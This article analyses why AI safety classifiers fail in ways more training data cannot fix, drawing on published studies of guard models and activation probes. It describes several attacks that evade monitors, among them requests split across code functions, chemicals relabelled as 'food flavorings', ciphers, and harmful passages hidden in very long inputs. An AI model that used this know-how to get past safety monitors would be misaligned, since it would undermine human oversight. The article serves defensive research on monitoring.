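# Safety classifier failures that more training data cannot fix

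## Safety classifiers and the sources of their errors

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is harmful. Companies run these classifiers alongside chatbots, coding agents and other products built on large language models. When a classifier flags something as harmful, the company may refuse the request, cut off the answer, hand the conversation to a weaker model or send it to a person for review. The main model is usually also trained to refuse harmful requests, but deliberate attacks get past this training too easily, which is why Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, turned to separate monitoring for Google's models.

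All safety classifiers make mistakes, and teams usually respond by labeling the mistakes, adding them to the training set and retraining. This often works, but some mistakes persist no matter how many times it is repeated. The cause may be the features the classifier uses, the way it combines them, or the absence of information needed to determine the right label. A team that can't tell which mistakes more data will fix either spends its budget on labels that don't help or rebuilds a system that only needed more examples.

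### Where a classifier sits and what it reads

A safety classifier can check the request, the answer, or both. An input guard checks the request before the main model starts work, so an early block also saves the compute needed to generate an answer. An output guard checks the answer and catches harmful results from innocent-looking requests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gives the example of an image generator producing an inappropriate picture from a harmless prompt. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bills blocked requests differently depending on whether the block came before or after the answer began.

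A classifier that reads only the request and another that reads only the answer can both miss an attack that spans the two. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found such attacks against Anthropic's earlier system, which used one classifier of each kind. In some, the attacker scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it and answer. In others, the attacker had the model rename chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to any reader who had not seen the request. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the answer as the model generates it. Red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) then found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, a little under half the rate for the older pair (13 in 695,000).

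The researchers took the classifier they had trained to read requests and, without special training, let it read whole exchanges. So most of the improvement probably came from changing the classifier's input, with no new examples of the attacks. The comparison is imperfect because the new system also applied a larger model to the answers, and two vulnerabilities are few to compute a rate from.

Classifiers also differ in what they take as input. A guard model takes the text itself. It is a separate language model, usually a small one that its developers have trained further on labelled text, and it runs beside the model it protects. An activation probe takes the protected model's activations, the internal numbers that the model already computes as it processes the text, and often just calculates a weighted sum of them. Probes need far less computation. The guard models in Anthropic's first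 system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate guard model needs about 8 billion.

Probes and guard models also make different mistakes, even when trained on the same kind of data. On about 7,000 attack conversations, a probe's scores agreed less with a guard model's scores than two guard models' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's and the guard model's scores let fewer attacks through than using either alone. A classifier's mistakes therefore depend on more than its training data.

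### The threshold and the two error rates

Most classifiers produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and flag an input when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive, 50 of them harmful and 950 harmless. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags 45 of the harmful requests and 19 of the harmless ones. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful inputs it misses, is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags, is 19 out of 950, or 2%. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.3 without retraining the classifier, it flags 48 of the harmful requests and 57 of the harmless ones, so the false negative rate falls to 4% and the false positive rate rises to 6%.

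The lower threshold makes more mistakes in total, 59 against 24, but whether it is worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A miss may let an AI agent carry out a dangerous action. A false alarm blocks a legitimate user, and *UniGuard* (2026) points out that false alarms may fall more often on people whose language or circumstances differ from the training data. Suppose a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, and the score is an accurate probability p that the input is harmful. If one false alarm counts as one unit of harm, flagging the input has an expected harm of 1 − p, and letting it through has an expected harm of c × p. Flagging is therefore the better choice when p exceeds 1/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 5% if a miss is 19 times as bad.

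In practice, developers choose thresholds in less tidy ways. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues mostly held the false alarm rate constant, setting each classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compared how many attacks got through. Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted sum in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks, because nearly all the requests the system handles are ordinary.

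A classifier's error rate also depends on the inputs it is tested on. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on examples they built from published safety policies. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, missed about 15% of the harmful items from messaging platforms and about 50% of those on code generation, so a single overall rate would not describe its performance on either.

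### Three parts of the total error

Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies learning from examples, divides a classifier's error by cause. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) begin with η(x). For a safety classifier, this is the probability that an input is harmful given x, which is everything the classifier reads about that input. The probability can fall between 0 and 1 because labellers make mistakes and the classes can overlap. In their example, someone who guesses a person's sex knowing only that the person is 1.70 metres tall may be wrong 40% of the time.

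The best possible classifier flags an input x whenever η(x), the probability that x should be flagged, is at least one half. Its chance of being wrong on x is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), and its overall error is the average of that chance over all inputs. No classifier that reads the same x can do better, so this is called the irreducible error, or Bayes error.

Real developers choose from a narrower range. They settle on a design, meaning an architecture, a size, a set of features and a training procedure, and that design has some best error of its own, the level it would approach with unlimited examples. The classifier they actually obtain comes from a finite sample and is usually a little worse again. So:

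total error = irreducible error + approximation error + estimation error

A classifier's error has three parts. The irreducible error is the error rate of the best conceivable classifier. The approximation error is the difference between that rate and the error rate of the best classifier with the chosen design. The estimation error is the difference between the error rate of the best classifier with that design and that of the classifier training actually produced. If the best conceivable classifier would err on 3% of inputs, the best one with this design would err on 8%, and the deployed one errs on 10%, then the irreducible error is 3 points, the approximation error is 5 and the estimation error is 2.

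The irreducible error depends on the inputs and their true labels, and the approximation error depends on those and on the classifier's design. Labeling more requests changes neither. The estimation error also depends on the classifier that training produces, which depends on the training sample, so it is the only term that more data can reduce.

More training data brings a classifier closer to the best its design can do when the examples are of the kind it will face in deployment. The theory behind this assumes that training examples and later inputs come independently from one unchanging source. This assumption often fails for safety classifiers, because attackers look for inputs unlike anything in the training set. More examples of last year's attacks improve a classifier's performance on those attacks but may do little against new ones.

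"Design" has to include the training procedure, as a simple example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf shows. Suppose every input has a 90% chance of carrying the label 1. The best classifier always answers 1 and errs 10% of the time. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example. The copied label and the true label each independently have a 10% chance of being 0, so they disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. This error rate is the same with a thousand training examples as with a billion. Taking a majority vote among the 100 nearest examples brings it close to 10% with no new data.

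Under the strict textbook definition, those 8 extra points are estimation error, because the nearest-neighbour method can represent the best answer but does not converge to it. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) also separates out optimization error, the gap between what the training algorithm reaches and the best possible fit to the training sample. For someone deciding whether to buy more labels, it makes more sense to attribute any error that would remain with unlimited examples to the design.

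Some authors call approximation and estimation error "bias" and "variance", though *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that the two pairs are similar but not identical. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) points out that when labels are noisy, raw error is a poor measure of a model because it includes error that no model could remove.

### Two classifiers with the same score

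Two hypothetical classifiers, A and B, each have an error of 10% after training on 10,000 examples. With n training examples, A's error is 10/√n and B's is 0.08 + 2/√n.

| Training examples | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 20% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 40,000 | 5% | 9% |
| 160,000 | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 8.2% |

With 10,000 training examples, A and B both have a 10% error rate, so that score can't distinguish them. Their earlier error rates differ but can easily mislead. At 2,500 examples, B had a much lower error rate, and a team choosing a design then would have chosen B. Another 990,000 labels reduce A's error by nine points and B's by 1.8. Even unlimited labels would reduce B's error by only two points, to 8%. That 8% is B's error floor, the error that remains however many examples of the same kind the team adds.

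The two formulas are idealized, but their shapes are realistic. Hutter notes in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) that the error of simple models typically falls in proportion to 1/√n or 1/n. For neural networks, Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained German-to-English translation models of two fixed sizes on increasing shares of a dataset in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). A falling power of n plus a constant fitted the error of both models to within 0.6%. The constant represents the error that remains once a model of that size has used up its capacity.

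Their curves fell more slowly than the 1/√n that theory predicts. Across translation, language modelling, image and speech tasks, with models that grew along with the data, error fell as n to a power between −0.07 and −0.35. Halving the error takes four times the data at 1/√n, about seven times at −0.35, and about 20,000 times at −0.07. A curve with an exponent of −0.07 has no floor mathematically, but no team could afford enough data to distinguish it from one that does. Curves are also easy to misjudge by eye. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, warns that some of the published plots for deep networks only suggest a power law, because nobody fitted them quantitatively.

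Some guard models and probes stop improving as their training data grows. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained guard models that write out their reasoning before the verdict. They scored the models by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful inputs caught with the share of flags that are correct. The average F1 was 0.828 with 500 examples, 0.842 with 5,000 and 0.841 with the full training set. In *PSRT* (2025), another family of guard models did not improve significantly when its training data grew from 2,500 examples to 40,000. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their data because more examples did not improve it.

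Some evidence suggests that more training data does help. *TRACE* (2026) compares two guard models built on the same base model, one trained on 1.19 million examples and the other on 2.80 million, and the model with more data scored better throughout. The comparison is weak, as the paper acknowledges, because the models also differ in data quality, labelling and training details.

A curve can flatten for several reasons. Sreedhar and colleagues tested against labels assigned by people and language models, and wrong labels in a test set hold down any classifier's score. Their curve also covers only one kind of example and one way of learning from it. When they continued training on hard cases near the decision boundary, F1 rose to 0.848, a gain only slightly larger than the variation between runs. *ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain from training a guard model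 on written explanations as well as labels. The model's average F1 over four test sets was 74.8 out of 100, compared with 72.3 for the same model trained on labels alone, although the labels-only version did slightly better on the dataset both had trained on.

### What a floor changes

Once a classifier is near its error floor, more labelling is a poor use of money. Classifier B, at 40,000 examples, can gain only one more point, however much the team spends on labels. A team can find this out in advance by extrapolating the learning curve from a few smaller training runs.

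A floor also makes test scores less trustworthy. Suppose the team runs B on 1,000 test requests and finds 100 mistakes. It labels those 100 requests, writes paraphrases of them, retrains B on the results, and repeats the test. The new score may be excellent even if the error rate on new requests has hardly changed. The nearest-neighbour classifier is the extreme case. It scores perfectly on its training examples, because each is its own nearest neighbour, but misclassifies 18% of new inputs. Careful teams design their tests to guard against this. Kramár and colleagues put each prompt in only one of their training, validation and test sets, and made every test set differ in character from the training data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their probe only on attacks by people whose attacks were never in the training data.

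Moving the threshold is the easiest response to a bad error rate, but when errors can't be reduced below some floor, it only trades missed harmful requests for blocked benign ones, or the reverse. Anthropic openly made this trade when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company initially blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to its less capable Opus 5 model, because a miss could be catastrophic. Across all subjects, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin, this time in cybersecurity, and accepted that the classifiers would continue to block some benign requests.

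In August 2026, Anthropic fixed only part of the problem with the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, added detailed exceptions for benign uses, generated new training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier. The system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests, and people asking about lab results or symptoms lost access to the better model much less often. Because the rules and the data changed together, it is unclear how much extra examples alone would have helped.

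Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and a sophisticated attacker can phrase a dangerous task as ordinary research. If the same words can come from either person, η(x) for those words has an intermediate value, and more labels only make the estimate of that value more precise. Anthropic therefore checks who is asking, through access programmes for verified researchers. Once a team has found an error floor, it usually moves from labelling to redesign or to a policy layer, a set of written rules that a model or ordinary code applies separately from the classifier's learned boundary.

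### Four kinds of failure

| Kind of failure | Cause | What more examples do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-limited | The training set has too few suitable examples | Remove the failure, with nothing else changed | Slang that is missing from the training set |
| Design-limited | The classifier combines or limits what it reads in the wrong way | Little, once the error has levelled off | One harmful line in a long file, averaged away |
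| Representation-limited | The features do not keep apart inputs that need different labels | Little, since the two groups still overlap | A threat and a news report of it, with nearly identical activations |
| Information-limited | The right label depends on something the classifier is not shown | Nothing | The same virology question from a vaccine researcher and from an attacker |

Data-limited failures correspond to estimation error, design-limited and representation-limited failures to approximation error, and information-limited failures to irreducible error. The match is loose for probes, because their only input is the activations. Overlap between classes in the activations is therefore irreducible for a probe, but for someone who can also read the text it is a fault of the features that the text might resolve.

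One classifier can have all four kinds of error at once, and so can a single group of its mistakes. Classifier B has an error floor of 8%, but the curve cannot show how much of that comes from each source. If 5 points come from the design and 3 from missing information, a perfect redesign would still leave a floor of 3%. At 10,000 examples, limited data adds another two points to B's error, so a team might reasonably label some more examples as well.

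Each label in the table also assumes a fixed design, input and budget, so a failure that data cannot fix is one that data cannot fix while those three stay the same. Results from Kramár and colleagues show how much this matters. They tested a simple probe that averages over all the tokens of a request. It missed 13.7% of short cyberattack requests, but 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long inputs, often hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already explained in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that averaging does badly here because the dangerous passage is a tiny fraction of the input and the rest outweighs it in the average.

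A more flexible probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9% of the long attacks when trained only on short inputs. Adding long inputs to the training data cut that to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive because their activations did not fit in the chips' memory. A probe based on the highest-scoring short stretch of text, also trained only on short inputs, missed 3.0%. Whether the flexible probe's failure was due to a shortage of data or to its design therefore depends on whether a team can afford to train it on long inputs.

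## The view that more and better data fixes most failures

Some people who build safety classifiers treat a persistent mistake as a gap in the training set until someone shows otherwise. When they find a new failure, they collect or generate examples of it and retrain the same classifier. They consider a new design only if the failure persists after retraining. They can accept that every design has an error floor, a rate of mistakes that more data cannot reduce, and still think that most of the failures a team meets occur while the classifier's error rate is well above that floor.

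### The case for starting with the data

The main argument for trying more data first is that it takes little time or labor to find out whether it fixes a failure. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor Technologies updates the small guard model it sells. A full round of generating examples, checking them and retraining takes 16 to 24 hours, about two of which need a person. A team that starts with a redesign may never learn that a few thousand examples would have fixed the failure.

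Missing training data can also make it seem that a type of guard model cannot handle a subject. In March 2026 Sangfor's guard had about 200,000 training records, yet its F1 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty was 21.6 out of 100. Qwen3Guard-8B, an open guard model from Alibaba with nearly five times as many parameters, scored 21.2. Sangfor's researchers then added at most 2,800 records on the subject and retrained, and the same architecture scored 99.0 on examples from live customer traffic.

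Adding a small amount of data can also greatly reduce false alarms. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined a guard model with an anomaly detector, which raises the score of any text that looks unlike the training data. The combined monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. After the researchers gave the detector 20 harmless Swahili conversations, the rate fell to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many real failures as before.

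Sometimes missing data explains only part of a failure. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that most guards built for AI agents are worse than ordinary guards at spotting openly harmful requests. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few of these requests, added 1,000 more, and concluded that the shortage explained some of the gap.

In each of these cases, the team already knew what was missing. A harder test of the view is whether a team can fill gaps that no one has found yet.

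### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, was an attempt to do that. The researchers started from written rules and generated nearly everything else:

1. They wrote a "constitution", which here means lists of restricted and permitted topics in plain language. In the chemical weapons version, the restricted list covers acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted list covers medicines, household products and school chemistry. It also covers harmful requests on other subjects, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier has only one job.
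2. They had a language model that does not refuse requests write questions in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out any refusals that had slipped in.
3. They multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past a model's safety training. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
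4. They gave a model descriptions of jailbreak techniques and had it write new attacks.
5. They added a pool of ordinary harmless text from contractors to keep false alarms down.
6. They trained one language model to judge requests and another to judge answers. The second model updates its score with every token, so the system can cut an answer off midway.

If the rules change, the team edits the lists and runs the remaining steps again.

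To test the result, the researchers combined many jailbreak techniques into attacks on ten chemical weapons questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of the attacks succeeded against Claude with only its safety training, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

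The fall from 86% to 4.4% is the difference between a system without classifiers and one with them, so it does not show that more data makes a classifier better. Other experiments in the paper test this more directly. When the researchers trained the same classifier on larger shares of the data, it caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. It also improved as they added more kinds of rewriting in step 3. Classifiers made by training a small Claude model on this data stopped more attacks than a larger Claude model with 32 of the training examples in its prompt.

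The data also seems to have reduced false alarms. An early prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, while a later version covering the same subject refused about 1.7%. The researchers had greatly extended the permitted list and added more kinds of rewriting, but they had also reset the thresholds and changed the underlying model, so the data can account for only part of the drop.

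Larger classifiers caught more attacks than smaller ones trained on the same amount of data, so data was not the only thing limiting performance. The researchers also warn that poor attack examples can make a classifier worse, and they advise checking that each generated attack draws a harmful answer from an unguarded model.

### A few attacks multiplied into many

Rules cannot anticipate every attack, so a team also needs to learn from the ones that get through. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this from very few examples in *Rapid Response*. They assumed the defender had seen one successful attack from each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 variants per strategy, in the style of the observed attack but with different requests. The researchers retrained a guard model on these variants and harmless requests, and set its threshold so that it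 would refuse no more often than the original.

The success rate of attacks using the same strategies then fell more than 240-fold. The researchers also tested modified attacks, such as ones that hid the request in a different cipher from the one in the training data, and the success rate of these fell more than 15-fold. Text-pattern filters that a language model wrote from the same examples did well on the original strategies but much worse on the modified ones.

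Peng and colleagues varied the number of generated variants from zero to 1,000 per attack strategy, repeating examples so that every training set was the same size. When the guard was trained only on copies of the observed attacks, 12% of the test attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of variants. Because the training sets were the same size, the improvement came from variety.

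The paper describes the limits of this method. Someone has to notice the new attack, and the harm done before the update has to be tolerable, so the method is a poor fit where one dangerous answer could be catastrophic. An attacker who knows how the defender generates variants may also be able to design attacks that the variants don't cover.

Later work mostly supports this view but also shows its limits. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that updates itself when it encounters unfamiliar attacks. The guard reached its best performance after a median of two update steps. It took longer to adapt to attacks that encoded the request or wrote it in Zulu, and its detection rate on those attacks often levelled off lower.

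Ming and colleagues report the closest thing to a field test. Between April and June 2026, 15 new kinds of threat got past Sangfor's guard, and the automated process closed the gap for 14 of them. For each threat, the process starts from at least 30 examples and generates about 4,000 records, half of them harmless. If the threat involves a new subject, the harmless records cover that subject too, to keep the guard from learning to block the whole topic. The process failed twice on the remaining threat, an attack in a language with little available text.

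The paper blames that failure on the language models that write the training data, which are weak in such languages. If that is right, the failure is still data-limited, and better examples would fix it. But the guard is itself a small language model and may read the language poorly, in which case even good examples would help less. Ming and colleagues did not run a test that separates the two explanations. Sangfor staff also co-wrote the paper, and the guard handles only single requests and single exchanges, so the 14 out of 15 should not be read as a rate for safety classifiers in general.

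### Probes trained on a handful of examples

For some failures, a team may never have more than a few real examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied how well probes work with one to ten real positive examples. They trained separate probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, and measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

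Negative examples are usually plentiful, and using many of them helped. With one to ten positive examples, training on 1,750 ordinary emails instead of a balanced set raised the AUC of the best spam probes by 0.045 on average. Using 340 honest answers raised the AUC of the honesty probes by 0.055. With 50 or more positive examples, the advantage almost disappeared.

Generated positive examples helped only in small amounts. Using a language model to double the number of spam emails helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the generating model's style. The researchers read the generated emails and found some of them highly similar.

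This seems to conflict with *Rapid Response*, where 1,000 variants of one attack worked well. Two features of that work may explain the better result. Peng and colleagues told the generator to change the harmful request each time, which forced some variety. They also retrained a guard model that had already learned a good deal about harm, while the probes were trained from scratch.

The title's claim is broader than the experiments support. The authors acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and they kept only the cases that the underlying model could already judge correctly. The result therefore applies where the model's activations already separate the two classes, and is little evidence about failures where they do not. On spam text messages, which come from a different source than the emails, the probes trained on many negatives caught slightly fewer positives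 than the probes trained on balanced data.

### A false correlation in the training data

Training data can also cause failures. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two public datasets that developers use to train guard models. WildGuardMix, the training set for the guard model WildGuard, contains 21,286 answers to harmful requests. All 10,651 refusals among them are labeled "unharmful". In the second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

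The pattern follows from how people build such datasets. They take harmless answers from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful answers from models without it. Even if every label is correct, a guard trained on these answers can learn to treat refusal language as a sign of safety, although an answer can contain both refusal language and harmful content.

The researchers measured how often refusal language led a guard to pass a harmful answer that it otherwise caught. For WildGuard this happened with 37.7% of the harmful answers in the test set, compared with 0.7% for unrelated sentences. The two GuardReasoner models, which were trained on GR-Train, failed on 21.7% and 16.0%. Two NVIDIA guards trained on the Aegis2 dataset failed on 5.6% and 4.9%, hardly more than with unrelated sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 generated safe answers that go beyond refusing by offering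 other help, explaining the danger or steering the conversation elsewhere, so the "unharmful" label in Aegis2 covers a much wider range of language.

This is good evidence that the training data matters, but not a controlled comparison. The guards differ in their underlying models and training methods, and the researchers did not train the same guard on each kind of data. Model size also plays a part, since the two GuardReasoner models were trained on the same dataset and the smaller one failed more often.

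Feng, Zang and colleagues also found a way to repair guards without retraining their weights. They learned an on/off switch for each attention head and neuron, using 300 examples of the error together with ordinary refusals and non-refusals. They then permanently switched off those that produced the error, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of all heads and neurons, depending on the guard. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the average F1 for detecting harm fell only from 75.3 to 75.0.

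The repair is incomplete. The smaller GuardReasoner model still failed on 11.7% of the harmful answers. Another small guard, Qwen3Guard-0.6B, caught 3.2 points fewer harmful answers overall. The tests also used public benchmarks, which may not resemble real traffic.

Still, the repair helps locate the fault. With a few components turned off, the guards classified most of the affected answers correctly, so the text contained enough information and the guards could use it. Training had made them give too much weight to refusal language. Adding harmful answers that contain refusal language to the training set seems likely to correct this too, but the researchers did not test it.

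### High scores that do not survive new prompts

The usual objection to the data view is that guard models have already been trained on a great deal of data, yet their high scores drop sharply on prompts they have not seen. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The table gives the results for seven of the guards.

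| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Share of all harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 82.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 78.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 77.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
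| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

Some of these drops come from the mix of prompts rather than from worse detection. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful, while the public set includes hundreds of harmless ones. A guard that rarely flags anything does well on harmless prompts, so it scores much better on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B catches only 21.8% of harmful prompts overall, so its 24.8% on the new prompts doesn't show a real drop in detection. By contrast, Qwen3Guard-8B's overall detection rate implies that it catches about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones.

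The new sample is entirely in English and small, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The researchers also wrote the prompts and may have chosen styles they expected to work. These limitations don't come close to explaining a fall of 57 points.

The drop has several possible causes, and each calls for a different response. The guard may lack examples. Many of the new prompts put a harmful request in a business or research setting, whereas the public ones tend to be openly harmful. In that case, suitable examples should close the gap. Alternatively, the guard may have been trained on the public prompts, so that 91.0% was not a fair measure of its ability. Young suspects this but says it cannot be proven. A model of this size and type may also be unable to recognize harmful requests framed this way, whatever examples it gets. Finally, some of the new prompts may have no reliable label.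 In one of Young's examples, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a database, and a real supplier might write the same thing.

Contamination is the easiest of these to check if the researcher has the training data. *StepGuard* removed 186 of its 3,000 training examples because their tools closely resembled tools in the benchmark. A guard retrained without them scored about as well, so this kind of overlap explained little of the original score.

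Large drops in detection also occur without contamination. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues trained their own guards on about 85,000 labelled conversations, from which they had excluded seven kinds of failure. At a 1% false positive rate, a guard based on Google's Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of harmful conversations of the kinds included in training, but an average of only 38.8% across the excluded kinds. It caught 82.7% of the answers in which an assistant tries to control the user, but none of those containing insecure code.

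Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a smaller gap with probes trained on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. The AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin removed each dataset from training in turn and tested the probe on it. Neither test used prompts from training, so memorized test items cannot explain the difference. A better explanation is that the probes learned to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognizing the dataset is often enough to get the label right. A separate classifier identified the dataset 96.6% of the time. The refusal data had the same kind of false correlation. Reweighting examples or balancing the classes did not close the gap.

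None of this identifies the cause of Qwen3Guard's drop. But it does make the public score a poor measure of how much more the guard could learn from data, because a guard can classify prompts from familiar sources correctly without recognizing what makes them harmful or safe.

### More data and different data

The debate is often confused because "more data" can mean either more examples from the source a team already uses or examples that source does not supply. Only the second kind is likely to correct a false correlation, and the first can make it worse.

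A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a learner estimates the chance that a refusal is harmful by Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary example of each outcome to the count. After h harmful cases among n refusals, the estimate is (h + 1)/(n + 2). WildGuardMix has 0 harmful cases among 10,651 refusals, so the estimate is about 1 in 10,700. Doubling the dataset by the same method would lower the estimate to about 1 in 21,300, making the learner more certain of something false. Adding 500 refusals with harmful content to the original set would raise it to about 1 in 22. Guard models do not calculate this way, but they learn from data with the same counts.

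The flat learning curve in *PSRT* came from the GuardReasoner training set, in which nearly every refusal is labelled harmless. The audit suggests that the curve may have flattened because the guard had learned what it could from this dataset, including its errors. A team that saw only the curve might instead conclude that the guard had reached the limit of its design.

Choosing examples well can also matter more than having many. When Ming and colleagues trained their guard to recognize requests that facilitate gambling, 2,740 examples selected around its existing mistakes gave an F1 of 98.6, against 97.3 for the full 4,000. But training only on the examples that the old guard found hard gave 90.1. In *UniGuard*, increasing the guard from 0.6 billion parameters to 4 or 8 billion brought only marginal gains on unfamiliar formats, and the researchers concluded that how they structured the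 training signal mattered more than model size.

Training on a wider variety of failures also has limits. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether it helps a guard recognize a kind of failure it has never seen. For each of their seven kinds, they trained one guard on the other six together and compared it with six separate guards, each trained on one of those six. They counted a conversation as caught by the separate guards if any of them flagged it, which controls for the chance that one of the six kinds resembles the missing one. The combined training helped a lot with scheming and hidden use of tools, but made little difference for most of the other kinds.

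Sangfor's guard followed a similar course in production. In March 2026, its F1 on requests disguised in mathematical notation was 58.0. The score was 68.7 after the company retrained the guard on five other threats, and 97.0 after it added examples of the disguise itself. The guard needed examples of each new threat, so someone had to notice the threat first. An automatic system for detecting unusual-looking text never flagged the territorial misinformation, because it looked like ordinary writing.

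## The view that the classifier's design sets the limit

A classifier can miss an attack despite having plenty of examples of it, because of how it combines many pieces of evidence into one score. People who think that design sets the limit usually point to long texts. A probe or guard model that catches a harmful request presented alone often misses the same request inside a long document, even though the correct label hasn't changed. The classifier has enough examples of that kind of harm to catch the request alone, so the miss comes from how much the surrounding text counts towards the score.

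### How averaging hides a harmful passage

An activation probe scores every token, and it needs a rule for turning those scores into one score for the whole text. The simplest rule is to take the average. Suppose a text has n tokens, of which k belong to a harmful passage. Each harmful token scores a, and each of the other n − k tokens scores b, which is lower. The average is then:

(k × a + (n − k) × b) / n = b + k(a − b)/n

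An entirely harmless text would score b. The harmful passage adds k(a − b)/n, which halves every time the text doubles in length. If the threshold t lies above b, the probe misses the passage once the text is longer than:

n* = k(a − b)/(t − b)

Suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens that score 5 each, the text's other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. Then n* is 20 × 6 / 1 = 120 tokens, about a paragraph. A text of 60 tokens scores 1, so the probe flags it. A text of 1,000 tokens scores −0.88, and one of 100,000 tokens scores −0.999, almost the same as a harmless text.

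Better training can widen the gap between a and b, but n* grows only in proportion to that gap. Catching the same 20 tokens in a text of 900,000 would require a gap between harmful and ordinary tokens 45,000 times as large as the gap between the threshold and ordinary tokens. Lowering the threshold does not help much either. For a text of 10,000 tokens it would have to be below −0.988, and any harmless text averaging −0.98 would then trigger a false alarm. The averages of real harmless texts probably vary by much more than that.

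A different scoring rule can remove the problem without new data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained a probe on averages as before but scored new texts with a running score. At each token, the running score becomes half its previous value plus half the new token's score. The highest value it reaches is the score of the whole text. In the example above, the running score climbs from −1 to more than 4 within three harmful tokens, however long the text is.

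The researchers tested both versions of the probe on requests for information about biological weapons. The averaging version did worse than the smallest guard model in the comparison, which cost about 0.6% as much to run as the main model. The version with the running score did better than a guard model that cost about 2% as much to run as the main model.

### Google's comparison of probe designs

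Kramár and colleagues compared many more designs in January 2026. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short single requests. To make long attacks for testing, they placed a harmful request before, after or between whole code repositories. They made harmless long texts in a similar way from ordinary coding requests, averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

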